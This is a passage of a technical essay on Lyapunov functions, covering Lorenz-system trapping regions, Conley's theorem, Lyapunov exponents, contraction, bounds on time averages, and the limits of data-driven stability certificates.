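V = r x^2 + σ y^2 + σ (z − 2r)^2.

Centring the last term on 2r makes all the xy terms cancel in V', along with the xyz terms, and what remains is

V' = −2σ (r x^2 + y^2 + b(z − r)^2 − b r^2).

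V therefore decreases outside the ellipsoid r x^2 + y^2 + b(z − r)^2 = b r^2 and increases inside it. The ellipsoid extends to ±8.6 in x, ±45.7 in y, and from 0 to 56 in z. All three equilibria lie on its surface, because V' is zero at any equilibrium.

If a sublevel set of V contains the ellipsoid in its interior, V' is negative on the set's boundary, so no trajectory can leave the set. Such a set is called a *trapping region*. *Rigorously proven chaos in chemical kinetics* (2024) uses the level V = 200^2, or 40,000, which is more than large enough. *Automatic Generation of Bounds for Polynomial Systems* (2017) derives the smallest level that works, σ b^2 r^2/(b − 1), or about 33,451.

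One can check this number by maximising V over the ellipsoid. For a given z, the sum r x^2 + y^2 is constant on the surface. V weights y^2 ten times as heavily as r x^2, so the maximum has x = 0. V is then a quadratic in z, which peaks at z = 11.2 with the value above.

For any c above 33,451, V' stays below some fixed negative number wherever V > c, so every trajectory enters the region V ≤ c in finite time. In the long run, |x| is therefore at most 34.6, |y| at most 57.9, and z at most 113.9.

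Using the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38) as the Lyapunov function tightens two of these bounds. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Compute Trapping Regions for Lossless Quadratic Systems* (2024) uses this function and finds a trapping ball of radius 39.25 by semidefinite programming, where an earlier analytic bound gave 101.33. The same calculation by hand as before also gives this radius, as b(σ + r)/(2√(b − 1)). Trajectories end up in both this ball and the previous region, so |y| is eventually at most 39.3 and z at most 77.3.

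To bound z from below, take W = x^2 − 2σz. Then W' = −bW − (2σ − b) x^2 ≤ −bW, so any positive value of W decays to zero. In the long run, z is therefore at least x^2/20, which is never negative.

None of these trapping regions describes the motion inside it. The regions have positive volume, but the equations shrink any volume of states by a factor of exp(σ + 1 + b), about 860,000, in each time unit, so trajectories settle on a set of zero volume. *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming* (Goluskin, 2016) reports that Warwick Tucker proved that this set, the Lorenz attractor, exists. It contains the origin and infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, and a chaotic trajectory eventually passes arbitrarily close to each of them.

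### Why no Lyapunov function can order the motion on the attractor

Let K be a closed and bounded set that no trajectory leaves. Suppose that one trajectory in K comes arbitrarily close to every state of K at arbitrarily late times. If V is a continuous function on K that never increases along trajectories, then V is constant on K.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Along the dense trajectory V never increases, and it is bounded below on K, so it tends to some limit L.

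2. Pick any state q in K. The trajectory passes closer and closer to q at a sequence of times that tends to infinity. Since V is continuous, its values at those times tend to V(q).

3. The same values also tend to L, so V(q) = L. As q was arbitrary, V equals L everywhere on K.

On such an attractor, a function that never increases has the same value at every state, so it can't be used to determine which of two states comes earlier on a trajectory or where the trajectory goes next. Searching with a larger neural network or a higher-degree polynomial would not help, because every function that never increases is constant on the attractor. The function that proves boundedness at r = 28 is not a counterexample, because it increases whenever a trajectory is inside the ellipsoid.

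*Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman, 2026) shows why the condition about late times matters, using the example x' = sin(x) on the interval from 0 to π. A single trajectory, followed over its whole past and future, covers everything between the two ends. But cos(x) can still fall all along it, because the trajectory never comes back.

### Conley's theorem

Charles Conley proved in 1978 that the only obstacle to a strictly decreasing function is a form of recurrence that allows small errors. A state p is *chain recurrent* if, for every ε > 0 and every T > 0, one can start at p and return to it in finitely many steps, each of which follows the system for at least time T and then jumps a distance less than ε. Bernardi and colleagues compare such a path to a trajectory whose positions are known only to within ε. Equilibria and periodic orbits are chain recurrent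 without any jumps. Every state of an attractor with a dense trajectory is also chain recurrent.

Two chain recurrent states belong to the same *component* if paths of this kind lead from each to the other, for every ε and T. A *complete Lyapunov function* is a continuous function g with three properties:

- g strictly falls along trajectories outside the chain recurrent set.
- g is constant on each component and has different values on different components.
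- The values of g on the chain recurrent set form a closed set that contains no interval.

Conley's theorem states that every continuous flow on a compact space, such as a closed and bounded set of states, has such a function. *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions* (Franks, 2017) proves the discrete-time version, for continuous maps with a continuous inverse, by building g from attractors. Here, an attractor A is a closed set with a neighbourhood that the map shrinks onto A. Its dual repeller A* is the set of states whose trajectories do not approach A.

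For a single attractor A, the construction starts with the ratio d(x, A)/(d(x, A) + d(x, A*)), where d is distance. This ratio is 0 on A and 1 on A*, but it may rise for a while along a trajectory. Its highest value from the current state onward can never rise, and a weighted average of that highest value over all future steps strictly falls at every state outside A and A*.

There are only countably many attractors, so one can number them and add up their functions g1, g2 and so on:

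g = 2 g1/3 + 2 g2/9 + 2 g3/27 + ...

A state is chain recurrent exactly when, for every n, it lies in the n-th attractor or in its dual repeller. Each gn is then 0 or 1, so the base-3 digits of g are all 0 or 2. The digits show which attractors contain the state, and two such states have the same digits exactly when they belong to the same component.

The Lorenz equations require a version of the result that does not assume compactness, because most trajectories leave every bounded region when followed backwards in time. Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2021), in *Existence of Complete Lyapunov Functions with Prescribed Orbital Derivative*, prove that a system on any open set of states has a complete Lyapunov function that is as smooth as f and falls at any chosen smooth rate, such as exactly 1, on a closed and bounded set away from the chain recurrent set. This justifies programs that look for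 a complete Lyapunov function by solving V' = −1 numerically.

Goluskin's description of the Lorenz system at r = 28 suggests three components: the attractor, which includes the origin, and each of the two nonzero equilibria, which lie close to the attractor but not on it. A complete Lyapunov function is then constant on the attractor, as the argument about dense trajectories requires, and has two different, higher values on the equilibria. It decreases along trajectories everywhere else. The function separates temporary motion from recurrent motion and gives the direction of travel between components, but it does not distinguish between points on the attractor.

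Chain recurrence can also include too many states. Bernardi and colleagues describe a flow on a circle with an arc of equilibria, where all other states move clockwise. Many small jumps can carry a path along the arc, so the whole circle is a single chain recurrent component and Conley's theorem gives only a constant function. Yet a function can fall at every moving state and rise again along the arc, where nothing moves. In 1978 Robert Easton proposed a stricter definition, *strong chain recurrence*, which requires the sum of all the jumps to be small. Only the equilibria on this circle meet it. Albert Fathi and Pierre Pageault proved the matching theorem for maps in 2015, and *A Conley-type decomposition of the strong chain recurrent set* (Bernardi and Florio, 2017) describes the corresponding set for flows.

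### Lyapunov exponents

A *Lyapunov exponent* is a different object from a Lyapunov function. It is the long-run average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If δ(t) is an infinitesimal displacement between two trajectories, the largest exponent is the limit, as t tends to infinity, of

(1/t) ln(|δ(t)|/|δ(0)|)

for almost every initial direction of δ. A system with three variables has three exponents. A tiny ball of starting states turns into an ellipsoid as the system runs, and each axis of the ellipsoid has its own average rate of growth or decay.

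One can estimate the largest exponent from a pair of simulated trajectories:

1. Run the system until it is close to the attractor.

2. Start a second trajectory at a small distance d from the first, for example 10^−8.

3. Run both for a short time s, measure the new distance, and record the logarithm of the new distance divided by d.

4. Move the second state along the line between the two until their distance is d again.

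5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The average of the recorded logarithms, divided by s, is the estimate.

Step 4 is necessary because two trajectories on a bounded attractor cannot keep moving apart forever. For this reason, Mathiesen and Cvitanović, in *Lyapunov exponents*, recommend the formula without rescaling only for times that are long but not too long. In the Lorenz system, an initial distance of 10^−8 grows to the size of the attractor in about 23 time units. Both trajectories stay in a ball of diameter 78.5, so by t = 1,000 the formula without rescaling gives at most 0.023, however chaotic the motion is.

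*Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software* gives the three exponents at r = 28, computed with rescaling, as about 0.906, 0 and −14.572. The middle one is zero because a displacement along the trajectory neither grows nor shrinks on average. Their sum must equal the rate at which volumes change, −(σ + 1 + b), or −13.667, and the listed values match it to within 0.001.

These values also give an estimate of the attractor's dimension, 2 + 0.906/14.572, or about 2.062, which is slightly higher than a surface's dimension of 2. Viswanath (2004) obtained 2.0627 from the system's unstable periodic orbits, a separate method that does not rely on one long chaotic run.

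An exponent of 0.906 means that small errors double about every 0.77 time units. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only 7.6 time units. This exponent applies to typical trajectories on the attractor. A trajectory that starts exactly at a nonzero equilibrium stays there, yet its largest exponent is still positive, at 0.094. A positive exponent therefore indicates chaos only if the motion is also bounded and non-repeating.

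### How far to trust an estimated exponent

Published error margins for the Lorenz exponents can be misleading. *Structural Distinction in ODE and PDE Chaos* (2026) reports 0.906 ± 0.001 for runs longer than about 100 time units, with b rounded to 2.66. But *Chaotic spin chains in AdS/CFT* (2022) finds that its estimates from 400-unit runs vary by at least 0.02 depending on the starting state. The margin of 0.001 probably reflects the variation within a single run rather than between runs.

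*Lyapunov exponents in constrained and unconstrained ordinary differential equations* measured both kinds of error for the negative exponent. The fit to one run had an error of 0.000009, but estimates from 50 runs of 5,000 time units differed by 0.0004, more than 40 times as much. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026), a tutorial that fits a line over only 25 time units, advises averaging over many simulations.

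At standard precision, rounding errors grow to the size of the attractor in about 40 time units. *Chaotic spin chains in AdS/CFT* uses 40-digit arithmetic, which delays this to about 100 time units, a quarter of the run. After that, the computed path no longer follows the true trajectory from the same starting point. The estimate then relies on the assumption that both visit each part of the attractor equally often, which is plausible, but the run does not prove it.

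A Lyapunov exponent estimated from a finite run can also have the wrong sign. The linear system with matrix [[−1, 100], [0, −2]] has a true exponent of −1, but its state can grow before it decays, and the first 0.68 time units from (1, 1) give an average rate of 4.3. A finite-time measurement therefore does not prove that a system is stable or chaotic, and this limit also applies to the chaos that researchers have measured in language models.

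| | Lyapunov function | Lyapunov exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs | The equations, or bounds on them, at every state in a region | A long trajectory and a way to follow small displacements from it |
| Gives | A proof of stability, convergence or boundedness for every start in the region | The average rate at which trajectories near that one separate |
| Leaves open | The order of events on a chaotic attractor, and, if a candidate fails, whether the system is stable | What happens after the run ends or from other starts, if one has only a finite-time estimate |

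### Ruling chaos out with contraction

A Lyapunov function of the *difference* between two trajectories can prove that there is no chaos. A system is *contracting* on a region if every pair of trajectories there draws together at some minimum rate. Let J be the Jacobian, which now varies from state to state, and let M be a fixed positive definite matrix. Suppose the region is convex, no trajectory leaves it, and for some a > 0

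v^T (J^T M + M J) v ≤ −2a v^T M v

for every vector v and at every state in the region. For two trajectories p(t) and q(t), the difference f(p) − f(q) is the average of J along the line segment from q to p, multiplied by p − q. The function W = (p − q)^T M (p − q) therefore satisfies W' ≤ −2aW, and the distance between the trajectories shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of exp(−at).

All Lyapunov exponents are then at most −a, which excludes chaos. If the region is also closed, every trajectory in it converges to a single equilibrium. This is because a trajectory and a copy of it that started slightly later draw together exponentially, so the velocity decays exponentially and the rest of the path has finite length. Two different equilibria could not draw together, so there is only one. Unlike the tests in earlier sections, the proof does not require knowing where the equilibrium is. For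 a map, the simplest version of the condition is |F(p) − F(q)| ≤ k |p − q| with k below 1.

For the Lorenz system, write u, v and w for the differences in x, y and z between two trajectories, and Y and Z for the averages of their two y values and two z values. With W = u^2/σ + v^2 + w^2, the products in the equations combine to give

W' = −2 (u^2 + v^2 + b w^2 − (1 + r − Z) u v − Y u w).

This is negative for all nonzero differences if (1 + r − Z)^2 + Y^2/b is below 4. When r is between 0 and 1, the condition holds throughout the set where x^2/σ + y^2 + z^2 is less than (1 − r)^2. This set is convex and no trajectory leaves it, so any two trajectories that start in it converge to each other. At r = 0.5, for example, the set includes all states with x = 0 and y^2 + z^2 below 0.25.

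Above r = 1, no region that contains two of the equilibria can be contracting, but the system need not be chaotic. At r = 10, for example, it has three equilibria, and typical trajectories settle at one of the two stable ones. If the contraction test fails with one matrix M, the region may still be contracting, since another M, or one that varies with the state, may work.

### Bounding long-time averages

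On a chaotic attractor one often wants an average, such as the mean heat flow, rather than a forecast of the path. A function V can bound such averages without ever having to decrease. Along any bounded trajectory, the average of V' up to time T is (V(x(T)) − V(x(0)))/T, which tends to zero. Adding V' to a quantity Φ therefore leaves its long-time average unchanged, and

average of Φ ≤ maximum over all states of (Φ + ∇V · f).

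The right-hand side does not involve trajectories. A V used in this way is called an *auxiliary function*. It need not be positive or have a minimum at an equilibrium. It may also rise and fall on the attractor, so the theorem about dense trajectories does not restrict it.

Goluskin gives a simple example using the Lorenz system. If V = x^2/(2σ), then V' = xy − x^2, so xy and x^2 have the same average on every trajectory. The average of xy is therefore never negative, although xy itself is negative on parts of the attractor.

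A less obvious choice, due to Edgar Knobloch, bounds the average of z^2. Take

V = (x^2/σ + y^2 + z^2 − 2(r − 1) z)/b.

Substituting the equations gives

z^2 + V' = (r − 1)^2 − (z − (r − 1))^2 − (2/b)(x − y)^2.

The subtracted terms are squares, so the average of z^2 is at most (r − 1)^2, or 729 at r = 28. The two nonzero equilibria attain this value, so no smaller bound holds for all trajectories. In Goluskin's simulation of a chaotic trajectory, the average was about 629. The bound is 16 per cent higher because it must also hold at the unstable equilibria, where the system is almost never found.

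Tobasco, Goluskin and Doering (2017), in *Optimal bounds and extremal trajectories for time averages in nonlinear dynamical systems*, proved that the method loses nothing in principle. If V may be any continuously differentiable function, the best bounds come arbitrarily close to the largest average that any trajectory attains. For polynomial equations, one can search for V by requiring U − Φ − ∇V · f to be a sum of squares, where U is the bound, and making U as small as possible. Not every nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares, so the theorem does not guarantee that this search finds the best bound. For the average of z^4 at r = 28 it comes very close:

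| Degree of V | Upper bound on the average of z^4 |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 635,908 |
| 6 | 595,152 |
| 8 | 592,935 |
| 10 | 592,827.568 |
| 12 | 592,827.344 |

The shortest periodic orbit has an average of about 592,827.338, so it seems to have the largest average of any trajectory. The chaotic average is about 579,300, only 2.3 per cent below the bound.

The calculation also shows where a trajectory with a nearly maximal average of Φ must spend most of its time. The gap U − Φ − ∇V · f is never negative, and its average along a trajectory is U minus the average of Φ. For the shortest periodic orbit and V of degree 10, this is about 0.23. The gap can therefore exceed 1,000 for at most 0.023 per cent of the time, and Tobasco and colleagues conclude that any trajectory with such a high average spends at least 99.97 per cent of its time where the gap is at most 1,000.

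Goluskin used interval arithmetic to bound the solver's rounding error for all eighteen averages he studied, and his bounds came within about 1 per cent of the largest averages he knew of. He notes that the bounds that use a V of degree 6 or more are not quite computer-assisted proofs, because the program that prepared the problems for the solver also rounded numbers, and this rounding was unchecked. Each bound took seconds to minutes to compute on one processor.

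*Optimal time averages in non-autonomous nonlinear dynamical systems* (2020) reports that polynomials of degree 8 or 10 are often enough for systems with few variables, a computation that an ordinary laptop can handle. *Finding extremal periodic orbits with polynomial optimisation* (2019) applies the method to a nine-variable model of fluid flow. As the number of variables increases, the matrices grow as quickly as they do in a search for Lyapunov functions.

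More computing power would not close the gap between the bounds and the chaotic averages. For every quantity Goluskin examined, some unstable periodic orbit or equilibrium had a higher average than the chaotic motion, and some had a lower one. He knew of no way to exclude the unstable orbits embedded in the attractor from the bounds. Adding a little noise to the equations might exclude them approximately, since the system would not stay on an unstable orbit, but he ran into numerical difficulties when he tried this.

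## Testing stability when the equations are unknown

Every test so far has used the equations to calculate how V changes. If the equations are unknown, one can still measure the system's velocity at chosen states or record trajectories. But the decrease condition must hold at every state in a region, and data cover only finitely many. Even perfect measurements therefore cannot verify the condition without some assumption or prior knowledge about how the system behaves between the measured states.

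### Two systems with the same data

Suppose we measure the velocity of a one-variable system at the 21 states 0, ±0.1, ±0.2, ..., ±1, and find −x every time. The obvious rule is x' = −x, which is exponentially stable at zero. But the rule

x' = −x + 0.1 sin(10πx)

gives the same 21 numbers, because the sine is zero at every multiple of 0.1. Its derivative at zero is −1 + π, about 2.14, so zero is unstable. A trajectory that starts at 0.001 moves away and settles at 0.074.

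More samples do not help. If they are a distance h apart, x' = −x + h sin(πx/h) agrees with x' = −x at all of them, but its equilibrium at zero is unstable however small h is, because the right-hand side has derivative −1 + π > 0 there. Recording trajectories doesn't help either. A finite recording of a moving system ends before the system reaches the equilibrium, so changing f inside a small ball that no recording enters can make the equilibrium unstable.

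Random sampling supports a weaker, statistical claim. If V decreases at all of N randomly drawn states, then with 95 per cent confidence, the states where it does not decrease make up less than about 3/N of the region. This claim needs no assumption about f, but it does not prove stability, because trajectories may lead to those states.

### What a bound on the slope adds

Suppose V' is at most −m at a sampled state, and we know V' changes by at most K per unit distance. Then V' is negative at every state within m/K of the sample. If such neighbourhoods cover a region, V falls throughout it.

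Since V' = ∇V · f, the number K depends on how fast ∇V and f change. We know how fast ∇V changes because we chose V. The *Lipschitz constant* L of f measures how fast f changes. It is the smallest number such that the velocities at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them.

The system with the sine has L = 1 + π, about 4.14. If we know this bound, the velocity within a distance d of a positive sample x is at most −x + 4.14d, which is negative for d below x/4.14. For the samples from 0.2 to 1, these neighbourhoods overlap and cover everything from 0.152 to 1. The same argument works for negative x by symmetry, so x^2 decreases wherever |x| is between 0.152 and 1, for every system that fits the data and the bound. All trajectories from [−1, 1] therefore end up between −0.152 and 0.152.

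The data don't determine what happens closer to zero. The state moves towards zero at both 0.1 and 0.2, but at 0.138 the bound allows it to move away at a rate of up to 0.057. With samples h apart, the undecided region extends to 1.52h, so finer sampling shrinks it but never removes it. A bound on the second derivative can remove it. If |f''| is at most B, the samples at 0 and h imply that f' equals −1 somewhere between them, so f'(0) is at most −1 + Bh, and zero is stable if h is below 1/B. For the system with the sine, B is about 99, so samples 0.1 apart are about ten times too far apart.

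L has to come from knowledge of the system, such as a physical limit on how sharply a force can vary, because the largest slope between samples is only a lower bound on L. In the example, every pair of samples gives a slope of exactly 1. Someone who added a 50 per cent safety margin and used L = 1.5 would wrongly conclude that the state moves inward everywhere from 0.034 to 1, when it actually moves outward up to 0.074.

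The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables n. If each sample covers a radius of 0.1 in every coordinate, covering the cube [−1, 1]^n takes 10^n samples. That is 100 for n = 2, a million for n = 6, and 10^896 for a state of 896 numbers. If the radius is measured in Euclidean distance instead, a simple grid for n = 6 needs about 240 million samples. The radius m/K also has to shrink as the samples approach the equilibrium, because V' tends to zero there.

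### Learning V from samples

*Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (Basu, Dey and Jagtap, 2025) builds the covering argument into the training of a neural network. The systems it covers run in discrete time and receive an external input at each step. The property to be proved is similar to contraction: any two trajectories draw together until their distance is within a bound set by the difference between their inputs. V is therefore a function of two states.

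They write each condition on V in the form "expression ≤ η" and train the network to make η as small as possible on the sampled states and inputs. If every state and input lies within ε of a sample, the conditions hold everywhere provided that

η + Kε ≤ 0.

This is the m/K rule with m = −η, where K combines the Lipschitz constants of f, the network and the other terms in the conditions. A matrix inequality keeps the network's constant below a chosen bound during training, so a successful run needs no separate solver. The drawback of working with pairs is that 100 sampled states and 10 sampled inputs produce a million cases of the decrease condition.

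Basu and colleagues treat f as unknown but assume its Lipschitz constants are known. They suggest estimating these constants from data, in which case the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

The theorem as they state it also has conditions that can never all be met. Two of them keep V(x, y) between two increasing functions of |x − y|, both zero when x = y. For a pair of identical states, these two reduce to −V ≤ η and V ≤ η, so η cannot be negative. But the condition η + Kε ≤ 0 requires a negative η. Leaving out pairs closer than some distance could repair this, but the result would then show only that trajectories approach each other to about that distance.

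### Fitting a model and allowing for its error

Another route is to fit a model g to the data and rely on the room for error that a strict decrease leaves. If |f − g| ≤ q throughout a region, the solvers for known equations only have to check that

∇V · g + q |∇V| < 0.

If the model g is the linearised pendulum with friction 0.5, and V is the earlier function 2.25 x1^2 + x1 x2 + 2 x2^2, then ∇V · g = −|x|^2 and |∇V| is at most 5.28 |x|. If the model's error is at most q, V therefore falls wherever |x| is above 5.28q. With q = 0.01, trajectories that start in a sublevel set inside the region end up within about 0.068 of the hanging position, but they need not converge to it. If the error is instead at most c|x| with c below 0.189, it vanishes at the equilibrium, V falls at every nonzero state, and the hanging position is asymptotically stable.

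Finding q is difficult because a small average error on new data does not bound the error at every state. *Kernel Methods for the Construction of Certified Lyapunov Functions* (Giesl, Hafstein and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Giesl, Hamzi, Rasmussen and Webster that approximates f from noisy recordings and then solves ∇V · f = −|x|^2 at finitely many points. For known f, the error in V' is at most C ρ^θ, where ρ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest of these points and θ depends on how smooth f is. The version for noisy data also has error estimates. Such estimates give the rate at which the error shrinks, but calculating a numerical bound requires the constant C, and finding C requires knowing something about f.

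### Koopman methods

A *Koopman eigenfunction* is a function φ of the state that grows or decays exactly exponentially along every trajectory:

φ(x(t)) = exp(λt) φ(x(0)), or equivalently ∇φ · f = λφ.

If all the λ are negative, sums of squares of such functions make natural Lyapunov functions. One of the examples in Giesl and colleagues is the system x1' = −2 x1, x2' = −3 (x2 − x1^2). Its eigenfunctions x1 and x2 + 3 x1^2 have λ = −2 and λ = −3. For V = x1^2 + (x2 + 3 x1^2)^2 one therefore gets

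V' = −4 x1^2 − 6 (x2 + 3 x1^2)^2,

which proves that the origin is globally asymptotically stable.

The first form of the definition involves only trajectories, so φ can be fitted to recordings without knowing f. The result is a candidate, and one must still prove that it decreases between the recordings. Giesl and colleagues use the second form and need f at every stage. They take λ and the linear part of φ from the Jacobian at the equilibrium, and compute the nonlinear part by imposing ∇φ · f = λφ at 3,600 points. They leave a version that works from trajectory measurements to future work. Their method also requires real values of λ, which excludes the pendulum with friction 0.5.

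For their final check, they divide a square into 23,328 triangles and replace V by a *piecewise affine* function, which equals a constant plus a linear term on each triangle. Because f is curved, V' may be positive inside a triangle even when it is negative at the corners, a problem that also affects methods based on data. So they add a correction to V' at each corner, proportional to a bound on the second derivatives of f and to the square of the triangle's size. In the example above, the correction is at most 0.0082 times the sum of the absolute values of V's two partial derivatives. V passes the corrected test everywhere except very close to the origin, where a quadratic function can be used instead.

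### Keeping every rule that fits the data

In *Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction*, Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and colleagues (2026) keep every rule f that agrees with the data and with a known Lipschitz bound, instead of choosing a single model. They then look for one V that decreases under all these rules.

1. At each state x, every data point limits each component of f(x) to an interval around its measured value, with a half-width equal to the Lipschitz bound times the distance to the data point. The intersection of these intervals over all data points gives a box of possible velocities.

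2. On each triangle the gradient of V is constant, so ∇V · f is linear in the velocity, and its largest value occurs at a corner of the box. Finitely many inequalities therefore cover all possible velocities at a given state.

3. A linear program chooses V so that these inequalities hold at the corners of the triangles.

4. If a box contains the zero velocity, the state might be an equilibrium and no V can be shown to decrease there. The program then asks for a new measurement at that state. It does the same where the decrease condition fails.

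For a pendulum with friction 2 on the square where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, the procedure took 147 measurements and about eight minutes on a laptop. The resulting region covers 49.8 per cent of the true region of attraction. For a Van der Pol oscillator run backwards, the procedure took 370 measurements, and the resulting region covers 45.5 per cent.

The method assumes that the system has an asymptotically stable equilibrium at a known position and behaves safely in a small neighbourhood of it, which for the pendulum is a square of half-width 0.1. It also takes the Lipschitz bounds as given. For the pendulum these are 1.15 and 3.15, close to the true constants of 1 and 3. Nobody would know the constants this closely if the equations were really unknown, and Khattabi and colleagues note that looser bounds require more data. They also warn that too low a bound produces contradictions,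 which appear as empty boxes. However, these contradictions won't reveal every bound that is too low. In the one-variable example, L = 1.5 is far too low but contradicts none of the data.

The corner problem comes up here too, because the range of possible velocities widens between data points. The box inside a triangle may therefore be larger than one would expect from the boxes at its corners. Checking the corners would be enough if the triangles followed the creases in the upper and lower bounds. Khattabi and colleagues describe this as the ideal, but they use an ordinary triangulation in their numerical examples. Their check at the corners therefore does not prove that the function decreases throughout the regions they report.

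### Recurrent Lyapunov functions

Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026), in *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*, avoid the search for an ordinary Lyapunov function V. Such a function is hard to find because trajectories must never leave its sublevel sets, so the shape of V has to match the motion. Their method requires only that trajectories keep returning to these sets.

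Let S be a closed and bounded region around an equilibrium p, and let τ be a time limit. A continuous function V, zero at p and positive elsewhere, is a *recurrent Lyapunov function* on S if, for every starting point x in S, there is a time s with 0 < s ≤ τ at which the trajectory from x is in S and V is no higher than at x. Before time s, V may rise and the trajectory may leave S. If such a V exists and f has a Lipschitz constant on every closed and bounded set, p is stable. If V is also strictly lower at time s than at x for every x other than p, all trajectories that start in S converge to p.

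The proof limits how far a trajectory can travel between visits. Within time τ it gets at most

F (exp(Lτ) − 1)/L

away from the set where it started, where F is the highest speed in that set. Speeds tend to zero near p, so a trajectory that starts in a small enough ball stays within any chosen tolerance of p until time τ. Now consider the states in this ball where V ≤ b, with b lower than every value of V in the shell between the ball and the tolerance. At some time up to τ, V is again at most b. The trajectory is then still within the tolerance and cannot be in the shell, so it is back among the states where it started. The same argument applies to the next stretch of time, and so on forever.

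For example, |x| is not a Lyapunov function for the earlier linear system with matrix [[−1, 100], [0, −2]]. But after 4.6 time units, every solution that starts away from the origin is closer to it than when it started, so |x| is a recurrent Lyapunov function with τ = 4.6.

Siegelmann and colleagues prove that this always works for exponentially stable equilibria. If |x(t) − p| ≤ C exp(−λt) |x(0) − p| in a ball around p, then the distance to p meets the stronger condition

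exp(αs) |x(s) − p| ≤ |x(0) − p| for some s up to τ

for any rate α below λ, as long as τ is at least ln(C)/(λ − α). Any norm can serve as the distance, with C adjusted to match. If the equilibrium is only asymptotically stable, any norm still decreases by some time up to τ from every start outside a small ball around p, and a smaller ball may need a larger τ. One therefore never has to design V. Instead, trajectories have to run for long enough.

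### How many trajectories the test needs

One trajectory can cover a whole ball of starting states. Let L now be a bound on the rate at which nearby trajectories separate, so that starts within r of x are within r exp(Lt) of its trajectory at time t. (For Euclidean distance, L is the largest eigenvalue of (J + J^T)/2 over the region, where J is the Jacobian.) If at some time t up to τ

exp(αt) (|x(t) − p| + r exp(Lt)) ≤ |x(0) − p| − r,

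then every start within r of x(0) meets the recurrence condition. On the left is the farthest from p that any of these trajectories can be, multiplied by exp(αt), and on the right is the nearest to p that any of them can have started.

The right-hand side has to be positive, so r must be smaller than the distance to p. Covering everything between distances ε and R with balls of equal size would take on the order of (R/ε)^d balls, where d is the number of variables. Siegelmann and colleagues instead make r proportional to the distance. They divide the region into shells, each smaller than the last by the same factor, so that every shell needs the same number of balls. The number of shells, and therefore of balls, grows only like ln(R/ε). They estimate that an earlier method by Boffi and colleagues, which learns V from trajectories, needs at least on the order of ε^(−2d) samples.

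Their full bound on the number of trajectories is

ln(R/ε) × 3^(d+1) × (2.718 d/β) × (2 + C^((1−β)/β))^(d/β), with β = (λ − α)/(λ + L).

For the linearised pendulum with friction 0.5, λ = 0.25, L = 0 and C = 1.29. With R = 1 the bound gives these numbers:

| Decay rate to certify | Trajectories, ε = 0.01 | Trajectories, ε = 0.0001 | Length of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 14,000 | 28,000 | 8.9 |
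| 0.125 | 159,000 | 317,000 | 13.6 |
| 0.2 | 21 billion | 42 billion | 38.4 |

Making ε a hundred times smaller only doubles the number, but would multiply it by about 10,000 if the balls were all the same size. Asking for a rate close to the true one greatly increases the number, and so does adding variables. With six variables and the same constants, the middle row would start at 530 billion. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the programs that Siegelmann and colleagues wrote use small balls only where larger ones fail.

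The test proves *practical* stability, meaning that trajectories eventually stay within some fixed distance of p. This distance is larger than ε because trajectories can leave the ball of radius ε between visits. The test does not show that trajectories converge to p, because it leaves out that ball. For the middle row of the table, the guaranteed distance is about 18ε, although in the linearised pendulum the distance to the equilibrium never increases.

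It also requires knowing the equilibrium and L, and being able to start the system in exactly the state one chooses and follow it without error. It would work on a simulator with hidden code, but not with only a log of past operation. Nor would it work on a language model that outsiders can reach only through its text, because they can't set its internal state.

L matters a great deal because it appears in an exponent. For three coupled oscillators, Siegelmann and colleagues used L = 13.3 and τ = 1.25. By time τ, the allowance for neighbouring trajectories has grown by a factor of 17 million, so in practice only early times can satisfy the inequality. They calculated L from the equations in this and their other experiments.

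They compared the trajectory method with a sum-of-squares program on systems with random quadratic terms. With two variables, the trajectory method certified decay rates between 0.34 and 0.44, while the sum-of-squares program certified rates between 0.22 and 0.36. But the trajectory method took 8 to 103 seconds, and the sum-of-squares program took about one second. With three variables, the trajectory method again certified higher rates and was faster, taking 50 to 131 seconds compared with 55 to 633.

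### Certificates fitted to recordings

The routes so far all assume something about f between the samples. Some papers promise certificates without any such assumption. Shen (2025), in *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, works with altitude data from a Scandinavian Airlines flight that lost height in severe turbulence over Greenland in 2024. Write z for the difference between the intended and the actual altitude. Shen trains a neural network to find a quadratic function of z and z' that falls at the recorded times, and then sets k to the smallest non-negative number for which V' ≤ k at all of them. For a period of normal flight the result is

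V = 0.2425 z^2 − 0.0268 z z' + 0.4804 z'^2, with k = 4.8871,

from which Shen concludes that the aircraft was *input-to-state stable*, meaning roughly that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations.

This doesn't follow, because every positive definite quadratic function has such a k on every finite recording, since a finite list of numbers has a largest member. The unstable system x' = x, recorded while x grows from 0.01 to 1, passes this test with V = x^2 and k = 2. Even if V' ≤ k held at every state, V could still rise by k per unit of time forever. Proving input-to-state stability requires V' ≤ −a(|x|) + g(|u|), where u is the disturbance and a and g are increasing functions that start at zero. The term −a(|x|) makes V fall whenever the state is large compared with the disturbance. Shen states this condition and then replaces it with V' ≤ k.

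The abstract also reports that within 60 seconds of the descent becoming abnormal, "no Lyapunov function could be constructed". But under the simplified condition, one can always be constructed. For example, z^2 + z'^2 satisfies the condition if k is large enough. The failure occurred in training, where the network's weights diverged, and Shen acknowledges that this does not prove instability. Training succeeded on data up to the onset of the incident, with k = 2.35. This is less than half the value for normal flight, though the comparison is loose because the two functions are scaled differently. Shen had resampled the data at 30-second intervals, so 60 seconds is two intervals.

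In a shorter paper, *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments*, Shen (2025) relies on the same condition to promise "data-driven stability guarantees" for robots, but reports no experiment.

Recordings like these would be more useful for refuting a certificate than for producing one. Suppose engineers had derived a function V and a limit on its growth from a model of the aircraft. If V rose faster than that limit in a single reliable recording, the model or the assumed size of the disturbances would be wrong.

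## Neural networks with a known Lyapunov function: Hopfield networks and gradient descent

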